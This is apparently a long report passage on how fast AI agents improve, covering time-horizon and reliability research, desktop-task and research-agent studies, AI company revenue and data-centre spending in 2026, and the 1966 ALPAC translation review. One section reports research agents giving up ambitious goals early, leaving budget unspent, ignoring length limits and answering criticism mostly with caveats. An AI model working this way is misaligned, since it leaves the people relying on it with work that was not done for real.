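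Even the 1.9 may be partly due to a larger model rather than to AI's help with research. Mythos Preview represented roughly six months of progress in three months, which Wiblin attributes to pretraining a new model rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. Over the next two months the pace seemed to return to normal, although Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. If Wiblin is right, companies responded to the rising cost of RL partly by going back to pretraining, and may do so again whenever they have enough new chips. Each return to pretraining would bring another jump, at several times the cost of the one before.

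The pace of progress alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid even when AI's contribution is not self-reinforcing, and that the contribution can become self-reinforcing before any acceleration is visible. Better evidence would include the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running agents, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

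## Reliability and realistic work

Many users need more from an agent than success half the time on tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to be right nearly every time, and much office work comes with vague instructions and no test to pass. Agents could have stopped improving in reliability and on loosely defined work while their 50% horizon kept doubling.

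### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors compound. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

Real tasks can be much longer. On *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of desktop work, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. An agent that got 99% of its steps right would complete 318 steps without a mistake only 4% of the time. To do so half the time, it could make only about one mistake in 460 steps.

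Recovering from mistakes improves these odds, but in the OSWorld tests agents spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to human working time. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

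*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *T* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32*T*. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of *T*, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fit METR's early data on six agents about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. If the curve is right and the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, agents would complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they first completed them half the time. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years.

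### Why a 12-hour horizon shrinks to about one hour

Claude Opus 4.6 does not fit the model well. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should be 0.32 × 12, or nearly 4 hours, but second-hand reports put it at about 70 minutes. Even a 50% horizon of 5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, would imply an 80% horizon of more than 90 minutes.

| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
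|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.6 fails on 70-minute tasks about three times as often as the model predicts, but does better than predicted on tasks longer than its horizon. One explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a task, so an agent that gets through the beginning will probably finish. Ord adopted this view in 2026, writing that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

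The other explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 6.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.21. This is well below 0.32, even though the failure rate is constant throughout each task.

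*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that we can't tell from METR's curve which of these explanations is right. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve can come from a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs provide better evidence. If the risk is constant, the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks of the same kind. If the risk falls, the share of one-hour tasks with two successes should be lower than that rate.

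In METR's older data, Zhao found that five leading models succeeded twice more often than a constant or falling risk would allow. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The method assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao notes that the result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

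The gap for Opus 4.6 therefore probably comes mainly from differences between tasks. It can't do some fairly short tasks, but it completes others that take a person a full day. Zhao cites a related analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who measured the horizon at which an agent succeeds in all four runs. On average across models, this horizon was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. With a constant failure rate on each task, it would have been four times shorter. Users who learn which tasks an agent can handle may therefore get more reliable work from it than its 80% horizon suggests.

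Very high reliability is harder to judge. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under Ord's model, but about 20 seconds if METR's curve is extended that far. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The 80% horizon is low but has been growing. It rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 70 minutes a year later. That is a doubling about every five and a half months, faster than METR's long-run trend, though METR changed some of its tasks in between. The 50% horizon grew twelvefold over the same year, so the gap between the two probably widened. OpenAI's results on its own research tasks remain the best evidence that growth at 80% has slowed since then.

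### Reliability across two years of models

A success rate doesn't measure how an agent behaves when a user repeats or rephrases a request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the paper used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

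They measured reliability in twelve ways, in four groups:

| Group | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar actions and at similar cost? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions? | Compare success with and without each change |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask it to rate its confidence after each task |
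| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm results? | Have a language model review the run |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can be consistent without being useful. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model has 20.5% accuracy on the airline tasks, but scores 0.76 for outcome consistency and 0.70 for overall reliability.

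Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

The overall score is a blunt measure, as a comparison of the least and most accurate agents makes clear:

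| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a score equal to its accuracy, so some of the gain in predictability may just be a gain in accuracy. Robustness was already high and had little room to rise.

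Consistency has improved more than the table suggests, because the weakest agent's consistency comes mostly from repeatedly failing the same tasks. Agents with accuracy between 44% and 53% score 0.55 to 0.73 for outcome consistency, while the four most accurate score 0.81 to 0.87. A score of 0.85 means that all five runs have the same outcome on roughly four tasks in five. Runs agree about as often in METR's data.

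Many models still lose accuracy when someone rewords the instructions. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some have become worse. When a model can't reliably identify its wrong answers, users have to check all of them.

Rabanser and colleagues corrected two problems before the final version. An earlier formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, and agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or online. The general trend held after the corrections. The study still covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

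In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

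The study gave successive models the same tests, so it can measure how quickly reliability improved. The improvement was slow, and on GAIA close to zero. But the study does not show that reliability used to improve faster, so it is evidence of slow progress rather than of a slowdown.

### Work without a neat specification

Agents often score low on tests of realistic work, but low scores don't show that progress is slow. An agent that goes from 5% to 10% on a test in a year is still weak, but it is improving faster than one that goes from 80% to 81%. Measuring the rate of improvement takes at least two scores on the same test from different times, and showing that it has slowed takes at least three.

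*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. A single round of results doesn't show how fast agents are improving, and these agents are now more than a year old.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result in June 2026, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose easier tasks take a person about two minutes.

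Agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check. They seldom failed because they could not click or write code. On the longest tasks, agents almost never completed the whole task but still earned much of the partial credit, as one would expect if errors compound.

OpenAI later reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that figure includes partial credit. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent can pass many of them without finishing the task. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper about agents that explore new software on their own, defines the partial score as the average of the task scores and the binary score as the share of tasks with full marks. Opus 4.8's comparable partial score was 54.8%.

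The same partial-credit score can correspond to very different numbers of completed tasks. Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. If OpenAI's agent earned the same share on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it earned 65% on them, it completed only about 22%, hardly more than Opus 4.8 did.

Partial scores are also comparable only if the tasks and tools are the same. *RSIAgent* reports results on 82 tasks that run offline, using the August release of the test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a scaffold for long tasks, uses all 108 tasks from a June release and lets its agent run shell commands as well as click. Most of the official baselines use only the graphical interface. The 20.6% therefore shows that performance was low in June. The rise in partial credit from 54.8% to 72.6% suggests fairly fast improvement, but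 the comparison rests on only two scores, from different teams.

Automatic scoring, which METR's horizon relies on, can also miss things users care about. A program that scores the leap-year fix checks whether the function returns 2. A maintainer would also want readable code and a new test, and would reject a fix that broke something else. In later work, METR had people judge agents' output as a whole, and the agents did substantially worse than under automatic scoring.

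This is evidence that agents perform at a lower level, but they could still be improving just as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields of work, although the horizons differed greatly. Those trends don't cover whole-work scoring, so the rate of improvement there remains unknown. Kwa and colleagues also saw agents struggle in environments where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information, which fits the failures on OSWorld 2.0.

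Research has even less of a fixed specification. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The agent could not look up the findings because nobody had published them. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

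The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

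Both agents also spent less than half of their model budget and ignored the paper's length limits. Stopping early is a spurious failure in METR's terms, but poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing is much closer to a real failure, because a reminder in the prompt would not obviously fix it. The same runs had both kinds of failure, so a scaffold that kept the agents working longer might have improved the papers without making them good.

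Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, and nearly all of them appeared again. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But neither paper was borderline, and both reviewers were confident in their scores.

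Two papers are a very small sample, and the low scores on them come from one point in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Comparable scores from successive models would show how quickly agents are improving at open-ended research.

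## Agents in business and the money behind them, 2025 to 2026

A business that buys an agent cares more about whether the agent pays for itself than about its time horizon. An agent that fails half of its long tasks can still be worth the money if its mistakes are cheap to catch. A company can also lose money on a more reliable agent if it never reorganises work around it. Business results are therefore only an indirect guide to what agents can do, but they are a better guide to whether funding will continue.

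### Early doubts

Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology, said in October 2025 that the supply of agentic products far exceeded demand. It expected richer companies to buy some of the weaker sellers and the others to lose out. In June, it had forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic projects by the end of 2027.

Neither warning was about agents no longer improving. Gartner called the underlying product "sound" and described the coming correction as a regular part of a product's life cycle. The forecast still has a year to run, and the 40% is hard to interpret without a comparison, since companies cancel many ordinary software projects too. A company that abandons its own agent to buy a better one has also cancelled a project, but it hasn't lost interest in agents.

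The same month, Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described a "cold snap" in which investors were looking harder at small and midsize start-ups and many corporate projects were in "pilot purgatory", meaning trials that never spread to the rest of the company. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester told her that companies had given up the idea that every employee needed a general-purpose agent at once, but were not pulling back from AI. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG regarded the stalled pilots as normal testing of a technology that was 15 months old. Both men work for firms that advise companies on technology, so they are not impartial, but use did grow over the following year.

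In mid-2025 MIT's Project NANDA reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and sceptics quoted this figure more than any other. It rests largely on a finding about custom tools built for particular tasks. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one into use and seen what users or executives considered a marked effect on productivity or profit. Most of the 95% had therefore never tried one, and a quarter of the organisations that had tried one succeeded by the report's own standard. The evidence came from interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at conferences and public accounts of about 300 projects. These samples are small and unlikely to be representative.

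In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He has better information than most critics, but his remark does not show that progress slowed, because agents could have improved at a steady pace while he expected them to speed up. Meta still raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year by $5 billion in October.

### More use, little effect on profit

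In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that agent adoption was still in single digits in nearly every business department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026).

Both can be true, because a company may be scaling agents in only one department. Suppose a large company has ten departments, and each has a 5% chance of using agents at scale. If the departments decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so agents can be common among large companies even if they do little of the work there. Departments in the same company probably influence each other, and the two figures cover different companies, so the match is partly luck.

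The share of companies that reported any effect on profit to McKinsey stayed at 37%. If agents brought quick profits, that share should have risen as more companies used them. But the share doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 5% would count the same in both years. A company that began scaling agents in the spring also had little time to see any gain by August.

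He and colleagues found that pull requests, the changes programmers propose to a shared codebase, doubled with the use of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A delay elsewhere in the process could produce this gap. Let *c* be the share of the time needed for a release that goes into writing code. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

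1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8).

With *c* at 0.36, the result is 1.3, or 30% more releases. So if coding took a little over a third of the time, and review, testing and approval took the rest, even a very good coding agent would add no more releases than Demirer and colleagues found. The 180% is the top of their range, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

Another possible explanation for the same numbers is that agents write code that needs more checking and repair, so people spend longer on review and the extra code leads to few extra releases. The flat downloads also suggest that much of the additional software may be unwanted.

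### Slow companies or weak agents

Weak returns can reflect how slowly companies change. Before an agent can issue refunds, for example, the company has to connect it to the payment system, write down rules that experienced staff know from memory, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Companies pay for this work before they see the savings, so one that spends $3 million this year to save $2 million in every later year will report a loss on the agent this year, even if the agent works equally well throughout.

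Curran said his clients were at this stage and had realised that they needed to put their data and documents in order before giving agents to everyone. He also blamed executives who issued orders such as "Every employee must use generative AI twice a day" without connecting them to any business goal. In Goldman's article, Bill Briggs, chief technology officer at the consulting firm Deloitte, compared AI to electricity and said it would eventually power everything without people noticing it. These are opinions, not measurements, from advisers whom companies pay to help them reorganise.

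There is better evidence that the agents are partly at fault. The Decoder reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects on tasks that need more judgement. Companies' slowness alone would not explain why agents do worse on the same kinds of work that they do badly in tests. Poor reliability also reduces savings, because employees have to spend time checking the agents' answers.

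The two explanations predict different results over time. If reorganisation is the obstacle, companies that began early should see their returns rise even if they keep the same agents, and new companies built around agents should do better than old ones. If the agents are the obstacle, early adopters should see little improvement until they get better models. A study that followed the same companies for several years and recorded which models each one used would help to separate the two explanations, which a survey with a new sample every year cannot do.

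A panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford University found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panellists wrote. Their report, published on 10 November 2026, is the third from the university's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which issues one every five years. The finding covers AI as a whole over the past five years, and agents were hardly usable for most of that time. It is therefore weak evidence about whether companies that adopted agents in 2026 will profit from them.

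Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and that in almost every function the expected cuts were larger than those already made. Overall employment figures did not show large job losses, but employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

### What the AI companies earn

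Customers have meanwhile paid the AI companies far more each year. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its revenue is better documented than that of its rivals:

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.8 billion | about −$1.7 billion |
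| April to June 2026 | about $11.5 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The yearly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the latest quarter from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The figures for the other two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the reported growth. US rules require the annual accounts in an IPO prospectus to be audited, but not the interim figures. The operating result excludes an accounting charge of about $72 billion in the first half of the year, which arose because Anthropic's rising value increased the recorded value of its convertible debt.

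OpenAI's figures are much less certain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 the news site Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of close to $70 billion. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is what a company would earn in a year if nothing changed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is similar, at about $68 billion.

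Sales on this scale are strong evidence of demand, and customers' experiments alone do not easily explain them, because existing customers have increased their spending so much. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), by September 2026 existing customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, so Anthropic was not simply selling more at a loss.

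But Anthropic's revenue is money its customers spend, and Anthropic counts it as soon as they use the model, long before they know whether the work was worth it. A company that moves from a trial with 20 employees to a rollout across 2,000 multiplies its bill a hundredfold, whether or not anyone has measured the savings. The totals also combine agents with chat and every other use of Claude, so they don't show how much customers spend on agents alone.

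Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly. Many have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. If one built its own model or moved to a cheaper one, Anthropic would lose a noticeable part of its income even if agents were as capable as before. Customers who keep paying at a similar level after a full year to compare the bill with the results would be better evidence of lasting value.

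Growth at Anthropic has already slowed. Revenue rose by about 140% from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slower quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, and expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, customers were switching to competitors rather than losing interest in the product. Total customer spending across all AI companies would show which happened, but OpenAI's numbers are too uncertain to add to Anthropic's.

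Anthropic needs the growth because it has committed to so much spending. According to The Tech Portal, it has agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, though Anthropic holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Some of the commitments are flexible. For example, starting in 2027 Anthropic can cancel its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036.

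### Who pays for the data centres

The companies on the other side of such agreements are building data centres faster than ever. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, account for much of the spending, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans for 2026 changed during the year (in billions of dollars):

| Date of plan | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
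|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | at least 140 (estimate) | at least 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and no company reports its spending on agents separately. Microsoft lowered its plan because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the small fall since July does not indicate weaker demand. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

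Their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, are growing quickly too. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Part of this growth comes from AI companies, including Anthropic, that are spending investors' money. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. When Anthropic went public, chip makers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of its shares privately. Some of that money will return to them as payment for chips and computing. The sales are real, but they depend partly on the sellers continuing to fund Anthropic.

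The bigger worry for investors is that some of these companies now spend more on building than they bring in. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion in free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion. The others must use savings, borrow or sell shares, so they now depend on what investors think of their plans.

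### The fall in technology shares, October and November 2026

Investors began to lose patience in October. The Nasdaq composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value, its largest fall ever. It had just reported slower advertising growth and kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion.

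In the US midterm elections a few days later, voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Shares in AI companies fell sharply. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Investors also feared that tougher rules and local opposition would make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

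Bank of America surveyed fund managers from 6 to 12 November, just after this drop. The net share who were "overweight" in technology stocks fell from 37% in October to 12%, the largest monthly fall since June 2006, Mint reports. This net figure is the share of managers who held more than the standard index does, minus the share who held less. A record net 38% thought that companies were investing too much. The bank's strategist Michael Hartnett concluded, "Euphoria on boom & AI over."

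About 52% of the managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020.

The survey is good evidence of a change of mood, but just 169 managers answered, and even after the fall more of them were overweight than underweight. Only about 3% expected a recession. Other strategists disagreed with Hartnett, including Morgan Stanley's, who thought the AI boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk". A manager can also believe companies are overspending on data centres and still think agents are useful.

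Nvidia makes most of the chips in these data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November after the company disclosed personal behaviour that breached its code of conduct. Five days later, Nvidia announced that quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) puts the company's forecast for the next quarter at about $130 billion. The resignation had nothing to do with demand for chips, and Nvidia had rehired Huang by 25 November.

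The results don't rule out a coming cut, because customers order chips well before Nvidia delivers them. The split between customers is more informative. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) gives data-centre sales of $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies, up 71% in a year, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, up 195%. The second group's faster growth suggests wider demand. But the group includes young companies that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, which would be among the first to stop buying if lenders lost confidence.

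Confidence briefly seemed to have returned when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83, above the range it first proposed, and they opened at $111.50, valuing it at about $2 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes one analyst who thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Within a week, the shares had traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price.

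By then the fall had spread. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, was briefly 20% below its October record, and the main index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June high. Good results no longer lifted share prices, and shares in the computer maker Dell fell even though it raised its forecasts for the third time that year. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the sell-off to rising costs, debt, the elections, proposed tariffs and higher inflation. None of these causes involves agents getting worse or improving more slowly. Share prices fall when investors expect less profit or want more reward for risk, and either can happen while the product improves.

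### Spending plans for 2027

At the end of November, companies still planned to spend more in 2027. Bank of America estimated that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion on data centres and other capital projects, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that estimate and a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion in debt. SpaceX planned to spend $278 billion, three times its plan for 2026. Nvidia raised its own growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it's 'business as usual' after Jensen Huang's departure*.

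These are estimates, intentions and a seller's forecast, and companies can change them within a quarter. Whether companies can carry out their plans depends on the cost of borrowing. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* puts the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, at almost 18%. If new lenders wanted the same return, every $1 billion CoreWeave borrowed would cost it about $180 million a year in interest, compared with $60 million at 6%. That difference could make an otherwise profitable data centre lose money. The cost of insuring against default also reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. Alphabet and Amazon have other large, profitable businesses, so they could keep building for longer than CoreWeave.

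The AI100 panel doubts that more spending will buy as much progress as it used to. It attributes the main advances of the past five years to more compute and data, but says that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 suggests that any such limit had not yet slowed progress. Longer reasoning would require more computing power each time someone uses a model, so the forecast doesn't imply that companies will need fewer data centres.

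If investors forced a cut, agents would probably improve more slowly, as the model by Whitfill and colleagues predicts. The slowdown would take time to appear, because companies would still have the chips they had already bought and the data centres they had nearly finished.

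## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1974

Governments paid for most early AI research, so officials and committees made the first large cuts. These affected American work on machine translation, British work on robots and language, and a few American laboratories that relied on Defense Department funding. Popular histories combine the cuts into a "first AI winter", usually dated from 1974 to 1980, although the term "AI winter" dates from 1984. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

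### Machine translation and ALPAC

During the Cold War, the US government wanted to read Soviet science quickly. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. Over the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for more ambitious projects at universities and companies.

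In 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The other members who completed the report were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the AI researcher Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

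ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judges machine translation mainly by whether it could save money or improve the service. The committee estimated what an agency would pay to have 11 million Russian words translated in a year:

| Method | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation, edited by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
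| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation, unedited | Unsatisfactory | at least $80,000 |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that hired freelance translators, delivered the same quality as edited machine translation for 40% less and promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average, mostly because of editing and production. Unedited machine output was slow to read. Hutchins explains that ALPAC assumed it took twice as long, which made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

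To measure translation quality, Carroll took three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought. He had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate 144 sentences on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant perfectly clear and 5 meant that the general idea emerged only after considerable study. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Another 18 raters, who could read Russian, ranked the translations in much the same way.

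ALPAC also found little need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, so even a free and perfect machine could not have saved more than that each year. The case against further spending depended on the small market as well as the poor output.

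The committee printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, pointed out that the older ones were easier to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its builders had chosen, while the later systems, two of them still prototypes, translated unprepared scientific text. He also thinks ALPAC emphasised the negative results of a test in which translators edited machine output. Eight translators found editing harder than translating, six found it about the same and eight found it easier, but the main report quotes at length a scientist who had found it a waste of time. Even so, Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

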